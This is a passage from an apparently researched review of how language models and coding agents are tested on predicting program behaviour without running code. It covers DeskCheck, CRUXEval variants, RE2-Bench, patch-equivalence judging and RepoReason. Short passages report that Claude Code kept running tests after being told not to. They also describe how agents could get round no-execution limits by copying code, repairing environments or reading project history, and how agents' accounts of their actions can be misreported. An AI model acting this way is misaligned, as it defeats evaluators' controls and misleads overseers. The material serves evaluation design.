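Liu and colleagues compared DeskCheck with more ordinary harnesses on 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers four programming languages and often requires fixes across several files. The baseline harness was mini-SWE-agent for the first two models below and a setup based on Claude Code for the third.

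| Model | Baseline | DeskCheck | Gain | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.72% | 65.25% | 10.53 points | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.08% | 59.37% | 6.29 points | $0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.82% | 51.16% | 8.34 points | $0.28 |

One experiment tested where the gain came from by removing all the added reasoning and then restoring it one stage at a time. It used MiniMax-M3 on 100 tasks, and every version could still write and run tests.

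| Reasoning restored in | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No stage | 53% |
| Localisation | 56% |
| Localisation and repair | 58% |
| Localisation, repair and audit | 61% |
| All four | 68% |

Without the reasoning, DeskCheck solved 53% of tasks, the same as mini-SWE-agent, so dividing the work into stages did not explain the improvement. The largest gain came from thinking about inputs and correct outputs before writing tests, which combines reasoning with execution. However, most of the gains were only two or three tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of any one stage.

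The models' predictions were not always right. The audit reported problems with 804 patches across the three models, and the models dismissed 262 of these reports as false alarms when they went to fix them. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the simulated steps matched real execution, so some of the gain may come from checking the patch more often, whether or not the model traces the code correctly. Still, DeskCheck weakens the assumption that an interpreter makes reasoning about execution unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also found unprompted reasoning about code in two-thirds of 7,955 transcripts.

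### When running the code is impossible or costly

Agents are also often unable to run the code. A project may need particular versions of dozens of other packages, and old versions may no longer install. Ludwig and colleagues gathered more than 180,000 repair tasks from about 3,500 projects, and only 13,500 of them came with a working environment.

A particular behaviour can be hard to trigger even in a working environment. One SWE-bench Pro task required a function to raise an error when called from a program's main process, but not when called from a process the program had started. An agent in mini-SWE-agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test for this, gave up and submitted a patch with the wrong condition. DeskCheck started from the same patch and found the mistake by tracing the code.

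Running code can also be slow. Lin and colleagues note that a full test suite can take minutes or even hours. Maimon and colleagues cite MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning projects and has runs of up to nine hours. If a model can predict from the code that a job will crash near the end, nobody has to run the job to find out. Untrusted code is also a safety risk, so someone has to build and maintain a sandbox for it, and a reviewer may want to know what a suspicious program does before running it.

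Training requires running code even more often. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and every attempt needs a score, which usually comes from running tests. This is manageable for small programs, and *CWM* describes a service that runs tens of thousands of code snippets per second. Whole projects are harder because each attempt needs its own environment. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to score attempts without running tests, which can also be used to check patches. Agents trained with its scores solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than agents trained with execution-based feedback. This result shows that scoring without execution can work, but not that it works through program reasoning, because a scoring model might rely on surface signs of quality instead of following the code.

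In all these settings, a test without an interpreter matches how the model is actually used. But the test's tasks should also resemble the real ones, because a high score on 13-line functions is weak evidence that a model can foresee a crash in a nine-hour training run.

### Claims about a model and claims about an agent

The objection is right about agents, and their scores can depend heavily on the harness. *CWM* reports SWE-bench Verified results for the full-size Code World Model in several harnesses. The model solved 37.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and between 36.0% and 42.6% in OpenHands, depending on how many turns it had. It solved 53.9% in Meta's own harness, but only 42.1% there when the team limited it to shell commands. The model was the same in every run, so each score reflects the harness as well as the model.

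Someone choosing an agent for a job should look at its score with its normal tools, in the harness they plan to use. A model-only score is a poor substitute, as the results for the 8-billion-parameter models show. But a researcher who claims that a model itself can follow a program has to test the model without the interpreter.

| Claim | Score it needs |
|---|---|
| This agent can fix a certain share of real issues | The agent's score with its normal tools and a named harness |
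| This agent depends on running code | Its scores on the same tasks with and without execution |
| This model can work out what a program does | A model-only score |
| Better program reasoning makes better agents | Model-only and agent scores, before and after training that improves the reasoning |

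## What do the benchmarks show when all tools are switched off?

Model-only evaluation is the simplest way to stop a model from running the code. It sets *e*, the share of questions the model answers by running the code, to zero in the earlier formula, so the score *S* equals the model's reasoning accuracy, *r*.

Even with tools switched off, a model's accuracy depends on how much reasoning it does, how the prompt is worded, and whether it saw the questions in training. Most current models can write out long reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, and a setting controls its length.

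CRUXEval is now too easy to distinguish between strong models, even with tools switched off. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 99.1% of its output questions correctly. GPT-4's best result in 2024 was 81%. Researchers have since tried longer-running programs, new inputs for the old functions, and code from real projects.

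### Longer runs and values along the way

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* has 400 cases from 371 programs. Hard LiveCodeBench problems supply 318 of the cases, and another collection of contest problems supplies 22. Thirty more are textbook algorithms, and the last 30 are different inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. One of the contest programs is built around the following loop, slightly simplified here:

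```
ans, cnt0, cnt1 = 0, 0, 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '1':
        dp1 = cnt0 + 1
        cnt0 = cnt1
    else:
        dp1 = cnt0 + cnt1
        cnt0 = 1
    cnt1 = dp1
    ans += dp1
print(ans)
```

S is a string of zeros and ones. For the five-character input 00110, the variables change as follows, and the program prints 9.

| Character read | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
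| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The long input for the same program is "01" repeated 501 times, or 1,002 characters. Each case has a short and a long input like these, and the benchmark turns them into four tasks:

| Task | Input | What the model must give | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 5 characters | What the program prints | 9 |
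| Long output | 1,002 characters | What the program prints | 251502 |
| State inside the loop | 1,002 characters | ans, cnt1 and dp1 after 501 rounds | 63250, 500, 500 |
| State after the loop | 1,002 characters | The same three variables at the end | 251502, 2, 2 |

A model could follow all 1,002 rounds one by one or use a shortcut. After one, two, three and four repeats of "01", ans is 2, 6, 12 and 20. Each repeat adds 2 more than the one before, so after *k* repeats ans is *k*(*k* + 1). After all 501 repeats, ans is 501 × 502, or 251,502. Halfway through, after 501 rounds, the program has read 250 full repeats and one extra 0, so ans is 250 × 251 + 500, or 63,250.

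The researchers tested four models without tools, three of them with reasoning both on and off. The prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format and nothing else. These are the percentages of correct answers, with missing replies counted as wrong:

| Model | Reasoning | Short output | Long output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
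| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be the newest model with published results on a test without tools. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 or later, so the best current models may well do better.

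Turning reasoning on raised a model's overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 74.8% on the questions it answered. These gaps are only rough measures of what reasoning adds, because GPT-5.6 Sol's "off" setting was the lowest one OpenAI offered, and companies' settings allow different amounts of computation. Still, a "no tools" score means little unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

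Accuracy was 15.9 points lower on long inputs than on short ones (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1), based on 2,397 comparisons in which the same model setting answered the same Python program with both inputs. In 528 comparisons, only the answer for the short input was right, and in 147, only the answer for the long input was. With reasoning on, those counts were 339 and 26, and accuracy was 22.8 points lower on the long inputs.

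But the extra rounds may not be the cause. A different input can also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers and longer outputs. In the example above, the short input gives a one-digit answer and the long one gives a six-digit answer. The state tasks differ in more ways, since they add code to the program, stop it at a chosen point and require several values at once. The researchers therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of a longer run or of a failure to keep track of variables. They suggest that future tests keep the branches fixed and vary only the amount of repeated work.

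They also lacked records of how much text the models wrote or why each reply ended, so some wrong answers may come from replies cut off by a length limit rather than from mistakes in reasoning. Some executions were too hard for every model. On the NetworkX routine, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and the other six settings got none right.

### New inputs for old functions

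For each of 684 short functions from CRUXEval, Spiess and colleagues altered the original input in ten ways without changing its type, then ran the unchanged function on each new input to get the correct output.

| Model | Original inputs | Changed inputs | Functions with every input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |

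The last column shows the share of functions for which the model got every input right, so it is bound to be lower than the average. If GPT-5.2's mistakes on the changed inputs had been scattered at random, it would have got every input right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796^10). The actual figure was 56%, so the mistakes were concentrated in some functions while the model handled many others reliably, which an average over single inputs can't show.

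Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model from August 2025, beat GPT-5.2, the flagship that OpenAI released four months later. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust. A simpler explanation is that they ran all three models with default settings, which differ in reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists that model's default as "none", while its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists GPT-5 Nano's as medium. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes Gemini 3 Pro as reasoning by default.

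OpenAI recommends asking GPT-5.2 to outline its steps before it answers when reasoning effort is set to "none". But Spiess and colleagues used a CRUXEval prompt that forbids any extra output. GPT-5.2 therefore probably answered without working anything out in writing, while the other two models reasoned first.

This could explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than the others on changed inputs, but not why it did so well on the original ones, where it had the same setting. It may have remembered many of the published questions, and about 80% may be what it can manage without written reasoning. Changing the code but keeping the original inputs had a similar effect. GPT-5.2 scored 75.8% with renamed variables and 76.4% with code rewritten to behave the same way. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4% and 95.8% on the same two tests.

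Memory doesn't easily explain another result. Spiess and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to pay attention to types and possible errors. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored only 76.2% on the original functions and inputs, which it should have remembered just as well. Its memory might depend on the exact wording of the published prompt, but nobody has shown this. In about 4% of cases, it predicted an error where it had previously given the right value, and the rest of the drop is unexplained. Repeating the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched on would show how much reasoning affects the score.

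The prompt made an even bigger difference on inputs that crash the function. The original prompt included no mention of crashes, and GPT-5.2 identified the right error only 14.8% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, it did so 80.6% of the time. The first score was low mostly because the prompt didn't make clear that an error was a valid answer.

### Code from real projects

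CRUXEval's functions are also much simpler than most code that programmers work with. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* introduces RE2-Bench, a set of 1,200 problems from older benchmarks and widely used Python projects. The researchers rated each candidate problem on nine measures, such as how deeply its loops are nested and how often it calls other libraries. A problem counted as complex if it was in the top quarter on at least six measures, and as simple if it was in the bottom quarter on at least six. No problem from CRUXEval or the other older program-reasoning benchmarks counted as complex.

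They tested five models, each in a stronger and a weaker reasoning version, on 500 of the problems. These are the average scores:

| Task | Simple code | Complex code |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 72.3% | 36.1% |
| Input prediction | 65.6% | 28.2% |

Part of the fall in input prediction comes from strict grading. Inputs in real projects are often objects with many fields, and one wrong field makes the whole answer wrong. With credit for each correct field, the models scored 60.8% on complex code and 77.9% on simple code, a much smaller gap. Partial credit made little difference to output prediction, where the models scored 40.2% on complex code and 73.7% on simple code.

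*Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The six models it tested did far worse on code from real projects than on CRUXEval, with reported drops of 52% on output prediction and 64% on input prediction.

On RE2-Bench, the versions with more reasoning scored only about 5 points higher than those with less or none, compared with 33 to 55 points on the checkpoint benchmark. The prompts probably account for much of the difference between the benchmarks. RE2-Bench's prompts include an example and an instruction to work step by step, so a model with its reasoning mode off can still write out the steps in its reply. The checkpoint benchmark's required format did not allow this. If this explanation is right, writing the steps down helps whether or not the model does it in a reasoning mode.

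### How simulation by hand goes wrong

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines the written steps behind wrong answers. The researchers gave 427 programs to DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and an OpenAI model that they call o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others. Each program had five ordinary inputs, five extreme but valid ones (such as an empty string or a very large number) and two invalid ones. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the kind of input.

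The researchers sorted the errors on valid inputs, about 1,400 in all, into nine types:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 127 | Counting from −11 up to −1 in a loop that never runs |
| Misreporting the result | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipping statements | 113 | Leaving out updates to a variable inside a loop |
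| Not checking a fact | 99 | Accepting 2,639 as a prime number (it is 7 × 13 × 29) |
| Misreading the input | 97 | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging that two different characters are equal |
| Built-in functions | 55 | Giving a wrong value for an MD5 hash |
| Hallucination | 34 | Reporting a time-out for a program that does finish |

Nearly half of the errors were in computation, and many of these had little to do with understanding the program. A model can correctly identify the calculation in a line of code and still get the result wrong. An MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, takes dozens of rounds of bit operations to compute, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to produce one without running code.

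In a follow-up experiment, Abdollahi and colleagues took 439 cases with computation errors. For each one, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the step that had gone wrong, then gave the model the correct value and the correct part of its reasoning to continue from. Correcting that one calculation fixed 59% of the cases and left 181 wrong answers. In those, some models failed to use the correct value and others made new mistakes.

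Other errors involve the meaning of the code. In one RE2-Bench problem, a function returns "nan", Python's marker for an undefined number, if either of its two inputs is infinite or nan. The first input was nan. Gemini 3 Pro treated it as finite, skipped the part of the condition that tests for nan, and followed the function to its end, wrongly predicting that it would return nothing.

Banning the interpreter can also make the test too hard for reasons unrelated to following code, as when a model fails because of a long multiplication. CRUXEval limited this problem by keeping the numbers small. Abdollahi and colleagues found nearly twice as many errors on extreme inputs as on ordinary ones. The programs that caused errors had fewer branches on average than the rest, so the inputs seem to have mattered more than the structure of the code. But on RE2-Bench, where the code varies much more,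 errors became more common as complexity rose.

### Remembered questions

A model tested without tools can still use what it memorised in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between having seen the test questions and having seen many similar ones. A model that has seen only three school maths problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to complete the next one as a familiar pattern.

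When a question uses new inputs, its answer is unlikely to be in the training data, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it. New inputs do less to stop a model from benefiting from familiarity with the program. The checkpoint benchmark uses its own inputs, but most of its programs solve published contest problems, and a model may recognise the algorithm. The researchers did not measure how much recognising it helped.

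The effect of training on similar questions is harder to judge. Training on execution traces raised the small Code World Model's output-prediction score by 29 points, which may be a real gain in skill. But this training also makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model handles code that looks different from its training examples.

Researchers can also test for memorised questions directly. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC, a method that compares a model's confidence in a test item with and without other examples before it. Extra examples usually make a model more confident about unfamiliar material, but they tend to disrupt its recall of memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and companies often restrict access to these. According to OpenAI's guide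 to GPT-5.2, users can request them only when the reasoning effort is "none".

### Is simulation in text a form of reasoning?

If a model writes out all 1,002 rounds of the loop above and correctly answers 251502, it has done what an interpreter does, only more slowly and with more risk of error. An interpreter doesn't understand what a program is for, so a critic could say the model has shown no understanding either.

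On the other hand, an interpreter has the rules of Python built in, while the model has to recall them and select the right one at each step. For instance, it has to apply the rule that a loop counting down from −11 to 0 never starts. Teachers give credit for the same work when students trace a program on paper. If the benchmarks are meant to measure the ability to work out what a program does without running it, simulating the program in text clearly counts.

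A trace is weaker evidence for the broader claim that a model understands the program, because it covers only one input and the model that wrote it may be unable to predict the result for another. A model that finds the formula *k*(*k* + 1) can give the result for every input made of repeated "01". The measure used by Spiess and colleagues comes closer to testing the broader claim because it requires correct answers for every input of a function, although a model that traced each input step by step could also pass.

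A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used. The checkpoint researchers point out that a model may simulate the steps, derive a formula or recognise a known algorithm. Some older models did not follow the steps faithfully even when asked to. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025), models had to write detailed logs of a program's execution. They often skipped ahead based on what the function seemed to be for, and they made more errors as the number of loop iterations grew.

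The length of a model's reasoning could help show whether it simulated the loop or used the formula. A full simulation should get longer as the input grows, while the formula takes about the same space for 500 repeats as for 5,000. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) measures how much text models write on CRUXEval, where the answers are short and nearly all the text is reasoning. Measuring this for one program with steadily longer inputs would be a more direct test, though a model might find the formula only after a long simulation.

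In a small pilot with 12 difficult programs, the checkpoint researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a shortcut, a correct rule about how the program's values develop. The model answered each program three times with the rule and three times without it. When it gave only the output, it got 26 out of 36 right with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to explain its answer, it got 24 right either way. In some of the wrong answers, it stated the rule correctly and then made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying a value.

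## Can an agent be let into a repository without being able to run it?

Model-only evaluation works when the question contains all the code that matters, as it does in CRUXEval. Large projects don't fit this format. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has about 776,000 lines of code, and the behaviour of one function may depend on definitions in several other files. An evaluator could put the relevant files in the prompt, but finding them is a large part of understanding an unfamiliar project. If the prompt leaves out a relevant file, the model has to guess what it contains.

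Judging a proposed fix raises the same problem, because the patch alone doesn't contain everything a judge may need to know. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: whether the failing behaviour ever reaches the function the patch changes, and whether an unusual solution fits the modules around it. A fair test of reasoning about a large project therefore has to let the agent search and read the files but not run the code.

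### Comparing two patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave agents a shell and up to 100 steps to explore a project. They did not install the packages the project needs, so the agents could not run its code or tests. They also disabled git so that the agents could not look through past changes. The agents could still write and run small Python scripts, for example to check how Python handles an unusual text pattern. This is auxiliary computation, in which an agent runs something other than the code under test.

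In the main task, the agent compares two patches for the same bug. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically on every valid input, so Ugare and Chandra use a narrower definition. Two patches are equivalent "modulo tests" if every test in the project's suite gives the same result, pass or fail, with either patch. The suite includes tests that should go from failing to passing after a correct fix, and existing tests that should keep passing. Two equivalent patches can still differ on an input that no test uses. An agent that could run the suite once with each patch would only have to compare the results to answer the question.

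One pair of patches comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Both change a method called y(), which returns the last two digits of a year, and both are meant to fix its output for years before 1000. They differ in one line:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

For the year 476, Python's built-in format() would pad the number to "0476", and the end of the line would keep the last two characters, "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing 476 by 100, also 76. An agent with no instructions on how to reason went through these steps and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

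But the file that contains y() also defines a function called format(). Python uses a file's own definitions before its built-in functions, so patch 1 calls Django's version. That version takes a date, and it treats the "d" in "04d" as the format code for the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so Python raises an error and the test for years before 1000 fails. Patch 2 doesn't call format() and passes, so the patches are not equivalent.

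Testing the expression from patch 1 in a small script outside Django would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer, because there it really does return "76" for the year 476. A script that included Django's own format() and the code it depends on could have exposed the error, but the agent would have had to find that function first.

The agent that got the answer right had to fill in a template, a method that Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning. The template has four parts:

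1. The agent states what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, it predicts the result with each patch and gives the steps through the code that lead there.
3. It names a test on which the patches differ, or argues that no such test exists.
4. It draws a conclusion from the definition of equivalence.

To write out the steps for patch 1, the agent searched for the definition of format() and found the one in Django's file.

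Ugare and Chandra tested the template on 170 pairs of patches that various agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They chose hard cases, including pairs that look alike even though only one fixes the bug. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each pair with and without the template.

| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Equivalent pairs | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 78.6% | 82.9% |
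| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

These percentages come from 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. The template therefore added 15 correct answers on equivalent pairs but only 3 on non-equivalent pairs, and the gain of 3 could easily be chance. The template mostly helped by stopping the agent from reporting differences that had no effect on the tests. The Django example, where it uncovered a hidden difference, is less typical. Even with the template, the agent missed a real difference in 12 pairs, usually because it had not followed every relevant path through the code or had overlooked something that a test checks.

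A second experiment is closer to practical use because it compares an agent's patch with a known correct one. Ugare and Chandra tested two models as judges of 200 patches, half of them correct, written by an agent using Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once, seeing the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Reply once, also seeing the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
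| Explore the project, with free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explore the project, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For comparison, a simple measure of text similarity reached 73%, with its cut-off chosen to suit these same patches. Exploring the project made no clear difference for Opus until it also had the template, which specified what to work out. The template roughly doubled the number of steps, to 43 for Sonnet and 38 for Opus. No judge in this experiment used the template without exploring, so it isn't clear how much of the 93% depends on having both.

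Opus with the template made three main kinds of error. It assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, it noticed real differences but wrongly decided that the tests would not detect them, and it guessed what outside library functions do from their names because their source code was missing. The guessing is partly a side effect of how the researchers prevented execution. Supplying the source would let the agent read what the functions do, but for a library written in Python, it would also provide most of what an interpreter needs to run them.

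Ugare and Chandra graded only the final yes-or-no answer, and they acknowledge that an agent can get it right through faulty reasoning. They also note that models may have seen SWE-bench material in training, though this should affect the comparison between prompts less than the absolute scores.

The template's effects were less consistent on other tasks. On 15 questions about how code works, it raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but barely changed Sonnet's. The agent got one of those questions wrong even though it carefully traced five functions. It concluded that a check for a missing directory was necessary, overlooking later code that already handled the problem, and the extra work made its wrong answer look better supported. On finding the faulty lines behind 90 Java bugs, the template raised Opus's score from 43.3% to 47.8%, while Sonnet's fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

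*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of template in a stricter setting. The agents could read files, search their text and look up file names, but had no shell. They had to predict whether a single patch would pass its tests, without a correct patch to compare it with. The projects were newer than the models, so the models were less likely to remember the fixes. Guessing would score 50% on both sets of patches.

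| Claude Opus 4.8 | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| 200 patches from DeepSWE | 65.5% | 69.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, so these small differences are weak evidence about the template. The scores are far below 93%, but the task, the projects and the tools all changed, so any of them could explain the gap. Still, the 93% clearly doesn't carry over to every judgement about a patch.

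Access to a project also doesn't guarantee that an agent will read it. In one of Ugare and Chandra's Java cases, an agent correctly named the faulty lines from the test alone, without opening a source file. After checking the tool logs from an earlier round of their bug-finding experiment, He and colleagues changed their harness so that certain tasks couldn't start until the agent had read some of the project. This improved results for every method they compared.

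### Predicting values in real projects

*From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) introduced RepoReason, a benchmark that extends output prediction to whole projects. Its 2,492 questions come from the tests of seven Python projects, which range in size from cachetools, with about 1,200 lines, to SymPy. A test normally runs some code and compares the result with an expected value. RepoReason hides the expected value, and the agent has to work it out. One question asks how many entries a cache holds after an update.

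Since the original tests are public, a model might remember their expected values. Li and colleagues therefore changed the tests in four stages:

1. GPT-5.2 rewrites a test with new variable names, layout and input values, but keeps its calls to the project's functions.
2. In the same rewrite, it replaces each comparison with a command that prints the actual value.
3. A computer runs the rewritten test and records what it prints.
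4. GPT-5.2 turns the recorded values back into comparisons, and a final run confirms that they pass.

One SymPy test originally solved 2 sin *x* − cos *x* = 0, with the answer atan(1/2), the angle whose tangent is 1/2. The new version solves 3 sin *x* − 2 cos *x* = 0, with the answer atan(2/3), so a model that recalls the published answer gets it wrong. The researchers also removed questions whose answers could vary between runs, such as those involving the current time.

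These changes lowered the score of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 73.15% to 60.96%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to memorisation, although the new values may also be harder to work out. They report that the model got 10.71% of the questions right in their original form and wrong in their new form. On a single set of questions, that share would be at least as large as the 12.19-point drop, so these figures can't all come from the same set. The project's own code stays unchanged, so it may still be familiar to the model.

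The agent receives the text of the new test with its expected values blanked out, the test's inputs, and a hint about the type of answer, such as a whole number. It works in a read-only mode of the OpenHands harness, which lets it search and read the project's files. The new test itself is not among those files. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
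| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 80.3% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 61.0% | 74.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9% | 75.9% | 30.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.7% | 69.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6% | 61.4% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, rated their difficulty and answered them, but its third place suggests that this gave it no great advantage. Scores depend heavily on the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 83% right on toolz, a small library of general-purpose functions, and 51% on SymPy, which supplies 1,000 of the questions.

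To find out what makes a question hard, Li and colleagues worked backwards through each test's execution trace from the hidden value, keeping only the statements that affected it. They then calculated three measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Value for one toolz test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading load | Lines of code in the functions involved | 59 |
| Simulation depth | Times that the relevant statements ran | 35 |
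| Integration width | Variables that the relevant code reads but never sets | 3 |

Accuracy fell as each measure rose, with marked drops beyond 600 lines of code and 100 executed statements. When the relevant code depended on more than 20 outside variables, most models other than Claude scored below 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that integration width is the main bottleneck. For GPT-5.2, it was the only measure still correlated with accuracy after they accounted for the other two. However, that correlation was −0.127, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in whether answers were right, so other factors must account for most of the questions' difficulty.

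Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test from Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. The code groups five people by city, using "SF" as the default city for one person who has none listed. It sorts the people by city first, so everyone in SF ends up in one group. The agent applied the default correctly and had read documentation that mentions the sorting, but its answer still contained two separate SF groups.

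### Three ways to prevent a run

An evaluator can tell an agent not to run the code, remove the tools for running it, or provide an environment where the code doesn't run.

| Method | What the agent may still be able to do | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Run the code anyway | Too high for agents that disobey |
| Removed tool | Find the answer in a file | Too high where results are on record |
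| Unrunnable environment | Run copied parts of the code, or repair the environment | Too high where the code is easy to copy or repair |

Telling the agent not to run the code is the weakest of these restrictions. Codebuff's *read-only-commander* (2025), an agent for answering questions about a codebase, has a tool for running terminal commands and is only instructed to use read-only ones. That may be adequate for a product, but in a test, the score would partly depend on whether the agent obeyed. Claude Code kept trying to run tests after Lin and colleagues had told it not to. An evaluator can look for violations in the transcripts, but finding them doesn't correct the score.

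Removing the tool for running code enforces the rule even if the agent doesn't cooperate. This works best when the harness offers only specific functions for reading and searching, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. A shell with a list of approved commands is riskier, because some search commands can also start other programs.

The agent may still find the answer in a file, such as a test with its expected values, a saved result from an earlier run, or an example in the documentation. For instance, the toolz function that computes running totals comes with a worked example that turns the numbers 1 to 5 into 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Learning from an example like this is part of reading code well, but copying the exact answer from a saved result is no better evidence of reasoning than copying it from an interpreter. New inputs make most recorded answers useless, but some still apply. If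 a test puts two different entries into an empty cache with room for two, the cache will hold two entries whatever their values are.

Removing every tool that runs code also rules out auxiliary computation, so slips in arithmetic lower the score, as they do in model-only evaluation.

An unrunnable environment can leave the agent an interpreter for such calculations, but how well it prevents execution depends on the project, because missing packages only stop code that needs them. A small library written entirely in Python may need no other packages, so the method that Ugare and Chandra used for Django would probably give little protection on a project like cachetools. In a larger project, an agent can copy a self-contained function into a script or write a simple stand-in for whatever is missing. Its score on a question about that function then mostly measures whether it found the right code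 to copy.

An agent may also be able to make the whole project run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes 397 software environments, 225 of which worked at the first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 167 of the other 172, with up to 80 turns for each and permission to edit only the file that specifies how the environment is built. Repair was the assigned task there, and an agent that can't install packages or rebuild its environment has fewer options. But an evaluator who relies on missing packages to prevent the code from running also has to stop the agent from installing them.

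An agent can also find solutions in the project history. In the BOBA environments, the history originally contained the solutions to later tasks, and information stored with the installed packages named the future version. The researchers deleted the later history. Disabling the git command, as Ugare and Chandra did, leaves the history on the disk unless someone also removes it.

By their own account, Ugare and Chandra only partly closed these gaps. They describe the agents' work as mainly reading, but they allowed the agents to run independent scripts and don't report how many they ran or whether any contained code copied from the project. On the 170 pairs, the agents with the template took nearly three times as many steps, which gave them more chances to run something. Copying the relevant code is hard when the answer depends on a large framework and its tests, so scripts probably don't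 explain most of the result. Still, the 93% measures reading and reasoning with an unknown amount of help from execution.

RepoReason goes further by combining a read-only agent with new inputs and keeping the new tests out of the project's files. However, Li and colleagues contradict themselves on the most important point, whether the agent can run code. They describe the agent as read-only, but an appendix on execution traces says it keeps unrestricted access to the "execution environment". They logged every tool call but do not report how many commands ran code, a count that would settle the question.

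Judging by their scores, the agents seem to have run little or no code. Running the test once answers any of these questions, so agents that could run the code freely should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 51% and 67%. Occasional runs would have raised the scores only slightly. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 67%, had run the code on a random tenth of the questions and got 99% of those right, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 63%.

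## How can one tell from a transcript whether the agent ran the code or reasoned about it?

An evaluator with a complete log can usually tell whether the code under test ran before the agent answered. If the agent ran nothing, it is much harder to tell how it reached its answer. Most agent tests produce a log that can show whether code ran, and a similar log could have settled whether RepoReason's agents ran any.

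### Classifying a transcript

The agent's own account of what it did is the least reliable part of a transcript, so it should come last:

1. List the tool calls that the harness carried out, with their results. A command that appears only in the agent's message doesn't count, because it may never have run.
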